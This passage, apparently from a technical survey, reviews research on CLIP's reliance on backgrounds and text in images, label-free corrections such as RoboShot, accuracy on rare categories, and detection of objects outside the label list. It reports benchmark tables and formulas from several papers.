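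They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife sightings, using animal names from ImageNet. They removed mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand, then labelled each picture with one of 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass, water or sky. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M then classified each photograph as one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's common group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its counter group.

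The result covers 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs in the common groups and 5,926 in the counter groups. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees, and for dung beetles from 56.9% on earth to 17.0% on a human hand.

### Model size, data size and data quality

The model used to choose the groups will inevitably show a large drop, so the results for other models matter more. The table shows 13 of the 21 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested. The last column is the error rate in the counter groups divided by the error rate in the common groups.

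| Image encoder | Training data | Common | Counter | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 1.8 |
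| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

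The drop is smaller for larger models. Among those trained on LAION-2B, it shrinks from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest encoder.

More data from the same source helps little. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but the drop shrinks by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs do better than models of the same size trained on LAION-2B. Data quality matters more. Training a ViT-L/14 on DataComp-1B or DFN-2B, which are web collections filtered much more strictly, reduces the drop to about 10 points.

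These improvements look smaller when measured by errors. The smallest and largest LAION-2B models in the table both make nearly twice as many mistakes in the counter groups as in the common groups. Across all 21 models the ratio lies between 1.5 and 2.1, and it doesn't fall as models get larger. Larger models and better data make CLIP more accurate in both groups, but its relative disadvantage in unusual settings remains. Wang and colleagues judge the larger models more favourably because they also find that these models have higher effective robustness.

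### The comparison with ImageNet models and the theoretical argument

Conventional ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP between the common and counter groups, the reverse of the usual result on shifted versions of ImageNet. But a CLIP model's errors determined which backgrounds went into the counter groups, so CounterAnimal is hardest for similar models, as ImageNet-A is for ResNets. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that ImageNet models generally depend less on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues biased the dataset this way to show that CLIP has learned spurious correlations of its own that don't appear in tests designed for ImageNet models.

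Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's objective protects against spurious features no better than ordinary supervised training does. The camel example shows why this is plausible. How strongly sand predicts a camel depends on the pictures, so sand would be equally useful to a classifier trained on the same pictures with the labels "camel" and "cow". When they tested the argument by fine-tuning CLIP models on datasets with artificial spurious features, the results supported it. The conclusion is also consistent with what Fang and colleagues had found for domain shift.

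### How much of the drop comes from the background?

The groups in CounterAnimal contain different photographs of different animals, so they differ in more than background. A flamingo in the sky is flying, and a vulture in a tree may be partly hidden. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, therefore removed the backgrounds. They cut out each object using a segmentation model, which outlines every object in a picture, then placed it on grey and enlarged it. CLIP classified each cut-out, and the researchers kept the answer for the one most likely to be the animal.

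If background reliance were the only cause, the gap between the groups should disappear, but for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 it only shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the counter photographs may simply be harder by roughly 8 to 10 points.

They chose the cut-out using the true label, which isn't available in practice, but choosing it by the confidence of several CLIP models gave almost the same gap, 8.8 points. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an extra input, and its gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is weaker evidence about backgrounds because AlphaCLIP still receives them as input. Removing the background may not explain all of the 6.5-point reduction on grey, since enlarging a small animal also makes it easier to recognise.

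Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. Their method sorts the small patches of a picture into groups with similar vectors, so that one group may cover the animal and another the water. It then prevents the encoder from using one group at a time. If $s$ is the similarity between the full picture and a label, and $s_k$ the similarity without group $k$, the importance of that group is

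$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j}(s-s_j)}$$

This gives a map of the regions that support a label. Agarwal and colleagues compared the map for each wrong answer with an outline of the true object, and counted the error as background-driven if the support came from outside that outline.

On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the counter photographs. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the common groups and 7.3% in the counter groups. As a share of all photographs in each set, they rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, which accounts for only about a tenth of the gap in error rates. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

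The method probably underestimates the effect of backgrounds. A grassy plain might change a close decision from jaguar to cheetah even though most of the support for "cheetah" comes from the animal's coat. The map would then highlight the animal, and the method would count the error as a confusion between species.

### What COVAR settles

Agarwal and colleagues built another test, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories, including vehicles as well as animals, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, which produced 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each picture, with changes in size, viewpoint, position, rotation, cropping or orientation, for a total of 396,000.

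Changing the background of the photographs lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing in a few categories to more than 50 points in others.

The next table shows nine of the 18 models they tested. All the pictures have new backgrounds, and those in the viewpoint and size columns also have a changed viewpoint or size, respectively. The last two columns give background-driven errors as a share of all errors. SigLIP 2 is a newer CLIP-type model from Google, trained with a different loss.

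| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, viewpoint also changed | Accuracy, size also changed | Background-driven, new background | Background-driven, size also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 21.8% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
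| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| SigLIP 2, SO/14 | 63.3% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 42.3% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

A new viewpoint lowers the score of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by another 26 points, and a change of size lowers it by another 27. Each of these drops is slightly larger than the drop from the new background alone. CounterAnimal doesn't control for viewpoint or size, so the drop it reports can't measure background reliance alone.

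Changing an object's size roughly doubles the share of background-driven errors in most models, as in the earlier example of the distant cow on sand. Changing the viewpoint hardly affects that share, so it seems to make the object itself harder to recognise. Mirroring, moving or cropping the picture makes little difference.

From OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to its larger ViT-L/14, accuracy on new backgrounds rises by 8.6 points, but background-driven errors stay at about 7% of all pictures. The two LAION-2B models in the table both have a rate of 6.8%. By this measure, larger models mainly avoid other kinds of mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend curated training data to reduce background reliance, but their evidence is mixed. The DataComp-1B version of ViT-L/14 does slightly better than the LAION-2B version, while the DataComp-1B version of ViT-B/32 does much worse than OpenAI's.

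COVAR doesn't show exactly how much backgrounds matter, because its pictures come from an editing model that may have distorted some of the objects. The 23.8-point drop includes the effect of any such distortion. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, background-driven errors account for only 7.5% of pictures with new backgrounds, far less than that drop. Either the editing did considerable damage or the method misses many errors that backgrounds cause.

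### Written words as a cue

Text in a picture can mislead CLIP even more directly. In a typographic attack, which Goh and colleagues described in 2021, someone adds a misleading word to a picture. For example, CLIP may classify a photograph of a cat as a dog if someone sticks a label that reads "dog" on it. Captions often repeat words in the picture, such as a brand name or the title on a book cover, so a model that learns to read can match more pictures to their captions.

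*From What to How* (2025) compares this weakness with others. A search for internal features of CLIP that contribute more than expected to confident ImageNet predictions found over 220 failure cases. They came from words with several meanings, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in pictures, and spurious visual correlations. CLIP was less affected by the visual correlations than ordinary linear classifiers, but it was significantly worse on ambiguous names and text in pictures. Larger versions of CLIP did better, and more detailed prompts helped most with text in pictures.

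*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2, which combines an image encoder with a language model. It tested the models on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, ImageNet pictures with digitally added words, and ImageNet-A. It also used pictures of animals generated from descriptions that an algorithm had altered step by step, for instance by adding fog, clothes or an unusual colour, until a classifier failed.

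SigLIP 2 was the most accurate in nearly all the classification tests. CLIP did worst on the generated animals, with 38.25% correct among ten categories. The algorithm had selected descriptions that caused errors, so low scores partly result from the test's design, and models that resemble the target classifier are at a disadvantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that SigLIP 2's training data may explain its lead, but they didn't test this. But on COVAR, which tests a different cue, the SigLIP 2 model in the table had a larger share of background-driven errors than most of the others.

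The audit also included six versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs with misleading labels, both lower than standard CLIP. Training a model to resist one kind of manipulation evidently doesn't protect it against others and can even make it more vulnerable to them.

Jia and colleagues left BLIP-2 out of the classification test because it isn't designed to choose among text labels. Added text had little effect on BLIP-2's segmentation, the task of outlining an object, but its overall accuracy on that task was poor. When text was added to a picture, heat maps of the regions behind CLIP's predictions shifted from the object to the words. Switching off a single attention head, a small unit that combines information from different parts of a picture, sometimes changed accuracy on pictures with added text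 by more than 15%. Jia and colleagues found no comparably consistent pattern for ImageNet-A or the generated animals, so removing a few heads might help against added text but probably not against the other problems.

### Corrections that need no labels

If a language model can predict which cue is misleading, a user can try to remove that cue from CLIP's vectors without labelling any images. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called RoboShot. The method prompts a language model for the spurious differences between the categories, and the output may be "water background" and "land background". CLIP's text encoder turns both phrases into vectors, and the difference between them gives a harmful direction $v$. Asking about the true differences, such as beak length, gives a helpful direction $u$ in the same way.

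RoboShot then removes the part of the image vector $x$ that lies along $v$ and adds to the part that lies along $u$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\langle x,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{\langle x,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}\,u$$

Here $\langle x,v\rangle$ is the dot product of $x$ and $v$. The full method also rescales $x$ to length 1 after each removal, but the following example leaves out this step.

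Adila and colleagues illustrate the steps with an image of a landbird over water and only two directions, "water" and "landbird". The image vector is (0.7, 0.3), so its water component is larger than its landbird component. The vector for the label "waterbird" is (0.4, −0.6) and the one for "landbird" is (−0.4, 0.6), because each label's vector partly reflects the bird's usual background. The vectors from the language model's answers are also imperfect, with $v$ = (0.9, 0.1) and $u$ = (0.1, 0.9).

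| Step | Image vector | Score for "waterbird" | Score for "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.700, 0.300) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Harmful direction removed | (−0.024, 0.220) | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Helpful direction boosted | (−0.001, 0.434) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

In this example, removing the water alone corrects the answer, and boosting the bird widens the margin. The first step removes more of the harmful part when the language model's answers match the true cues more closely. If those answers are perfect, the second step doubles the helpful part.

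Adila and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved by about 16% on average across nine image and text datasets. The table shows some of the image results, including the failures. ALIGN and AltCLIP are CLIP-type models from other developers. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and VLCS combines four photo collections.

| Dataset and model | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
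|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 54.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 45.2% | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 35.8% | 54.8% | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.0% | 72.0% | 50.9% |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.3% | 82.6% | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| CelebA, AltCLIP | 79.7% | 77.2% | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| PACS, ALIGN | 77.1% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
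| VLCS, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.2% | 12.6% | 72.6% | 71.1% |

RoboShot raises worst-group accuracy in most cases, but lowers it for ALIGN on both Waterbirds and PACS. Adila and colleagues call the loss in overall accuracy trivial, which is true on average but not on Waterbirds, where CLIP ViT-L/14 loses 8.8 points and AltCLIP loses 11.6. Some loss is expected when most birds appear against their usual background, because the background is then a useful cue. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a user's images break the usual pairing of object and background.

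The results also depend on the language model. With ChatGPT's answers, CLIP ViT-B/32 reached 54.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, but with answers from three weaker language models it reached only 32.4% to 39.9%. On PACS, all three weaker models gave a worst-group accuracy below the 82.1% that CLIP reached without correction. Naming the background in the labels, as in "waterbird with land background", is also unreliable. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 43.5% for CLIP ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 27.3% to 10.4% for ViT-L/14.

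Cutting the object out of its background is another option that needs no labels. When Rubinstein and colleagues chose the cut-out by confidence instead of the true label, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.6% to 86.8%, but accuracy on a version of ImageNet with randomly exchanged backgrounds fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. When they used the true label to choose, the figures were 96.0% on Waterbirds and 95.2% on the ImageNet version, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding which object to classify.

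Labelled examples can define a harmful direction more precisely than a language model's output, but removing that direction can still have side effects. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding such directions in CLIP and other image models from pictures with and without a given feature, using Waterbirds, CounterAnimal and other datasets. It also tested whether removing a direction changed accuracy on pictures without the feature. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, separated the features best. Removing the directions it found still did some damage, often more than removing those found by methods based on sparse autoencoders.

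## How does CLIP handle rare categories and objects outside its label list?

A misleading background does the most harm when CLIP recognises the object itself poorly, for instance because the category was rare in its training data. Training on more pictures of that category should help in such cases. Semantic shift is a separate problem that occurs when the user's label list has no name for the object, even if CLIP recognises the object well.

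### How accuracy depends on frequency

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) studied how CLIP's accuracy on a category depends on how often that category appears in the training data. The researchers collected 4,029 concepts, mostly category names and objects mentioned in captions, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each one appears in training datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs.

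Captions often leave out what a picture shows, so the team searched both the captions and the pictures for each concept. A text search found the captions that contained the concept's words, and the image-tagging model RAM++ found the pictures that showed it. The team counted a pair only if both searches found the concept. In 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of YFCC-15M's, the picture and its caption had no concept in common.

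The team compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models on 17 classification datasets. Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pairs that show the category, and the slope $b$ is the gain in accuracy for each tenfold increase in $f$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ is 10 percentage points and that CLIP is right 30% of the time on a category with 100 pairs.

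| Training pairs with the category | Accuracy (invented) | Extra pairs for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

Doubling the number of pairs would add only 3 points of accuracy, and each further 3 points would require another doubling, which is why the title refers to exponential data. The line has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

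Rare categories are a lasting weakness of models trained on web data. More than two thirds of the concepts were almost negligibly frequent relative to the size of the collections. Different collections also tend to lack the same concepts, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their concept frequencies, so switching to another web collection would fill few of the gaps.

The trend compares different categories, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if developers added pictures of one category. Rare categories may also be harder for other reasons, such as a rare snake looking much like other snakes. Udandarao and colleagues checked alternative explanations in two ways. First, they removed the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to the test images and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. The trend also held for models trained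 on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a different distribution of concepts. The second check is better evidence that frequency itself matters, because a different distribution changes which categories are rare.

The team then built a test called *Let It Wag!* from the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 images with hand-checked labels. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, even though they had to choose among only 290 labels instead of 1,000. The gap was smaller for stronger models. Among high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on *Let It Wag!*.

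### Why CLIP copes better with imbalance than ordinary classifiers

Ordinary classifiers' accuracy on a category depends even more than CLIP's on how often the category occurs in training. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, ranked the ImageNet categories by their frequency in the training data and by a model's accuracy on them. The correlation between the two rankings was weaker for CLIP models than for ordinary classifiers, and it weakened further as CLIP's training data grew.

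The weak correlation that Wen and colleagues found is compatible with the steady trend that Udandarao and colleagues found, because frequency can predict the average accuracy of a large group of categories well and still be a poor guide to any one of them. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over many categories of similar frequency, which evens out their differences. Wen and colleagues looked at each category separately, where other causes of error also affect the result. For instance, ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as categories, and no amount of training data will separate them reliably.

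Part of CLIP's advantage seems to come from its training task. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all categories, so a rare category always competes with all the common ones. CLIP compares a picture only with the texts in the same batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains about 600 of the 1,000 categories, and a batch from the web covers a far smaller share of everything in the training data. Many common categories are therefore missing from each comparison, which gives the model more chance to learn the rare ones.

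To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to choose among only a random subset of the categories at each step. Their predictions became much less biased towards common categories, about as unbiased as those of a CLIP model trained on template captions such as "a photo of a dog". This part of CLIP's advantage therefore doesn't require language. Subsets of around 100 categories worked best.

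Detailed captions may help models with rare categories without helping them with new styles. Among models trained on the photographers' own titles, descriptions and tags, those trained on fuller texts were more accurate, and their accuracy depended less on how often a category appeared in the training data. Fang and colleagues found no such benefit for robustness to domain shift.

CLIP tolerates imbalanced training data only up to a point. Wen and colleagues left only one image, or none, of certain categories in ImageNet-Captions, and a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those categories. It did much better with the text encoder from a pretrained CLIP model, but that encoder had already learned about the categories from web captions, so they were new only to the image encoder.

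Models trained on 12 to 15 million image-text pairs had trouble telling their weakest categories from most others, while models trained on 400 million or more confused their weakest categories with only a few similar ones.

### Common objects in unusual company

An object that is common in the training data can still appear next to something it rarely accompanies. CLIP had trouble with new combinations of object and style, but the evidence on new combinations of objects is mixed.

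*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tests CLIP on retrieval, which means finding the picture that fits a text or the text that fits a picture. The objects in each test example all occur in the training data, but never all together. CLIP had the correct picture among its top ten results about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones, but it did slightly worse on the new combinations when searching for texts.

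The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, $\sqrt{f_1 f_2}$ for two objects, predicted success well. Under this measure, one rare object cancels much of the benefit of a common one. For example, if one object occurs 100,000 times and the other 10 times, the mean is 1,000, the same as for two objects that occur 1,000 times each.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a clearer weakness in classification. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M's captions using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

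$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The numerator is the probability that both words occur in a caption, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. If "dog" occurs in 1% of captions and "broom" in 0.1%, both would occur in 0.001% by chance. The PMI is $\log 10$ if they occur together ten times as often as that, and $-\log 10$ if they occur together a tenth as often. Dividing by the individual frequencies separates unusual pairs from pairs that are uncommon only because one of the words is rare.

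Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet category together with another object. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points less accurate on the 5% of pictures with the most unusual pairs than on the 5% with the most typical ones. A much larger encoder reduced this gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

The image generator may draw unusual pairs less well, which could account for some of the gap. Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points, although every photograph had something pasted on it. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on other edited photographs but made almost no difference on the generated pictures. The accuracy of LLaVA, a multimodal language model that uses CLIP's image encoder, also depended on PMI.

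The results may differ because the text in retrieval names several objects, while a classification label names only one. In retrieval, each object that CLIP recognises helps it find the match. In classification, the other object in the image acts as a distraction, much like a misleading background. CLIP may be able to recognise both objects and still give the wrong answer because they rarely appeared together in its training data.

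### Detecting an object that no label names

Suppose the label list is "horse", "leopard" and "jaguar", and the photograph shows a zebra. The photograph's similarities to the three labels might be 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19. With CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the softmax then gives "horse" a probability of 98%.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned the softmax into a detector by raising the temperature. Their maximum concept matching (MCM) score is the highest probability on the list:

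$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

As before, $s_i$ is the similarity between the picture and label $i$, $K$ is the number of labels and $\tau$ is the temperature, which Ming and colleagues set to 1. The detector needs no training and no examples of unknown objects.

The next table compares the zebra with a photograph of a jaguar, which is on the list. All similarities are invented.

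| Photograph | horse | leopard | jaguar | Score at $\tau$ = 0.01 | Score at $\tau$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (unknown) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 97.6% | 34.3% |
| Jaguar (known) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 35.1% |

At the low temperature, the zebra scores higher than the jaguar, so no threshold could accept the jaguar and reject the zebra. The score depends almost entirely on the lead over the runner-up, and the jaguar's lead is small because leopards look similar. At the higher temperature, the order is correct. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, explain why with an approximation that holds when $\tau$ is much larger than the differences between the similarities:

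$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_i s_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j\right)$$

The score now measures how far the best label is above the average for the whole list. It is 0.053 for the jaguar and 0.03 for the zebra.

At this temperature, the score can't be read as the probability that the label is right. In one test with 100 categories, the threshold was about 0.011, barely above the 0.01 each label would get if all the similarities were equal.

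Ming and colleagues used ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the label list and took the unknown images from four other collections, leaving out categories that overlap with ImageNet. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, scoring each image by its highest similarity to any label after a softmax gave an average FPR95 of 42.7% and AUROC of 90.8%. Without the softmax, the results were worse, at 69.1% and 83.6%. With the softmax, the larger ViT-L/14 reached 38.2% and 91.5%, and averaging five phrasings of each label lowered its FPR95 to 35.2%.

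Shorter, more specialised lists gave far better results. FPR95 was 0.08% when the known categories were car models and 1.7% when they were cat and dog breeds. But the unknown images were the same pictures of nature, scenes and textures, which are easy to tell from cars and pets.

### Negative labels

If CLIP can compare a zebra only with "horse", "leopard" and "jaguar", it has no way to register that something else fits better. Negative labels give it alternatives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, took tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words. CLIP's text encoder measured how similar each word was to the known labels, and they kept the 10,000 least similar words. This method, called NegLabel, scores a picture by the share of the softmax that goes to the known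 labels:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\tilde{s}_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\tilde{s}_j$ is the similarity to negative label $j$, and $M$ is the number of negative labels. Suppose "striped" is the only negative label, with a similarity of 0.26 to the zebra and 0.20 to the jaguar. At a temperature of 0.01, the zebra's score falls to 12%, while the jaguar's stays above 99.9%. The jaguar's resemblance to a leopard no longer lowers its score, because the score adds up all the known labels.

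One negative label will miss most unknown objects, and it may match a known one by accident. Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to show why many labels work better. Suppose a known image matches each negative label with a probability of 1% and an unknown image with a probability of 3%. With 100 negative labels, the known image matches one on average and the unknown image matches three, and chance variation makes the two hard to tell apart. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 300, and the counts typically vary by only 10 and 17. This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the matches are independent, while a picture that matches "river" will probably match "stream" as well. To limit the effect of accidental matches, Jiang and colleagues split the labels into groups and average the groups' scores.

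On the ImageNet test, NegLabel reached an average FPR95 of 25.4% and an AUROC of 94.2%. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) improves slightly on these results by choosing the negative labels differently. The table gives FPR95 for each collection of unknown images.

| Unknown images | MCM, ViT-B/16 | MCM, ViT-L/14 | NegLabel, ViT-L/14 | Debiased mining, ViT-L/14 |
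|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 30.9% | 28.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.6% | 29.0% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Places (scenes) | 44.7% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 30.1% |
| Textures | 57.8% | 59.9% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Average | 42.7% | 38.2% | 23.8% | 21.6% |

The last two columns come from a version of the encoder that takes larger images, which may explain part of the improvement. With ViT-L/14, NegLabel improves on MCM most on iNaturalist, by about 27 points, followed by Textures, by about 19.

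### What happens when the correct label is missing

The unknown images in these tests differ a lot from most ImageNet categories. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder test. Each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs is classified once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label removed, so every answer in the second run is wrong. The test checks whether the model's confidence separates these errors from the correct answers in the first run.

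CLIP handles objects outside its label list poorly. Miller and colleagues set its threshold to keep 95% of its correct answers. About 34,000 of the 50,000 errors were also accepted, so only 46.2% of all accepted answers were correct. When they instead required 95% of accepted answers to be correct, CLIP kept only 3.4% of its correct answers. The AUROC was 79.7%, well below the figures for the easier tests, probably because removing one ImageNet label often leaves similar ones, such as "leopard" when "jaguar" is removed.

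These precision figures assume one unknown image for every known one. If a smaller proportion of images are unknown, precision at the same threshold will be higher, but the system will still accept the same share of the unknown ones.

Using every noun in the dictionary as a label is not a practical way to cover unknown objects. When Miller and colleagues added more and more WordNet categories that were related to ImageNet's, but not too closely, both accuracy and the detection of unknown objects got worse. Each new label is another possible wrong answer for a picture that CLIP would otherwise have classified correctly.

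Another experiment used random strings of letters, such as "braxl", as negative labels. The model rejects a picture as unknown if one of these strings fits it better than every real label. The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 strings to the labels of six models that match images with text. The precision columns give the share of accepted answers that are correct when the threshold is set to keep 95% of correct answers.

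| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Unknown images still given a label | Precision, before | Precision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 70% | 46.2% | 49.8% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 61.2% | 75% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 58.2% | 69% | 46.0% | 50.9% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 69.0% | 52% | 52.1% | 60.2% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 46% | 52.8% | 66.1% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 42% | 54.7% | 68.2% |

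Before random strings were added to the label list, all the models gave every unknown image one of the known labels. The models then chose the strings for between a quarter and more than half of these images, but accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points because they also chose them for some known images. For CLIP, precision hardly improved. Miller and colleagues found that in some models the strings mainly removed low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would have caught anyway.

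NegLabel avoids part of this problem because it uses its negative labels only to accept or reject a picture, and CLIP still chooses the category from the known labels alone. But at the threshold used for FPR95, NegLabel rejects 5% of pictures from known categories by definition.

### Unknown classes close to the known ones

A detector is most useful when an unknown object looks like a known one, since a person might then accept the wrong label too. Ming and colleagues tested this with ten ImageNet categories as the known classes and 20 similar ones as the unknown classes, with pairs such as dogs and wolves. MCM's FPR95 was 5.0%, and 12.9% when they swapped the two sets. With so few labels, most unknown objects have only one or two close neighbours on the list.

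*COOkeD* (2025) compares MCM, NegLabel and other CLIP-based detectors, and finds that unknown classes are much harder to detect when they resemble the known ones. Extending the list of known classes from 200 to all 1,000 ImageNet categories lowered performance on similar unknown classes by more than 10 points. With a collection of textures as the known classes, no CLIP-based detector exceeded an AUROC of 70% on similar unknown images. NegLabel was often worse than MCM in this setting. This may be partly because it discards the words closest to the known labels when choosing negative labels. If "horse" is a known label, "zebra" would be a useful negative label, but NegLabel would probably discard it. *COOkeD*'s own method does better by adding a classifier trained on labelled examples of the known classes.

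The test images can also distort such results. De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph from Places that duplicates one in ImageNet, so a detector that correctly recognises it is marked wrong. The NINCO dataset, which takes its unknown classes from several earlier datasets, avoids this by leaving out images that show an ImageNet category. Tu and colleagues included NINCO in their evaluation of CLIP models and found that, among models with the same training source, more accurate ones also tended to detect unknown classes better.

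### No detector works best everywhere

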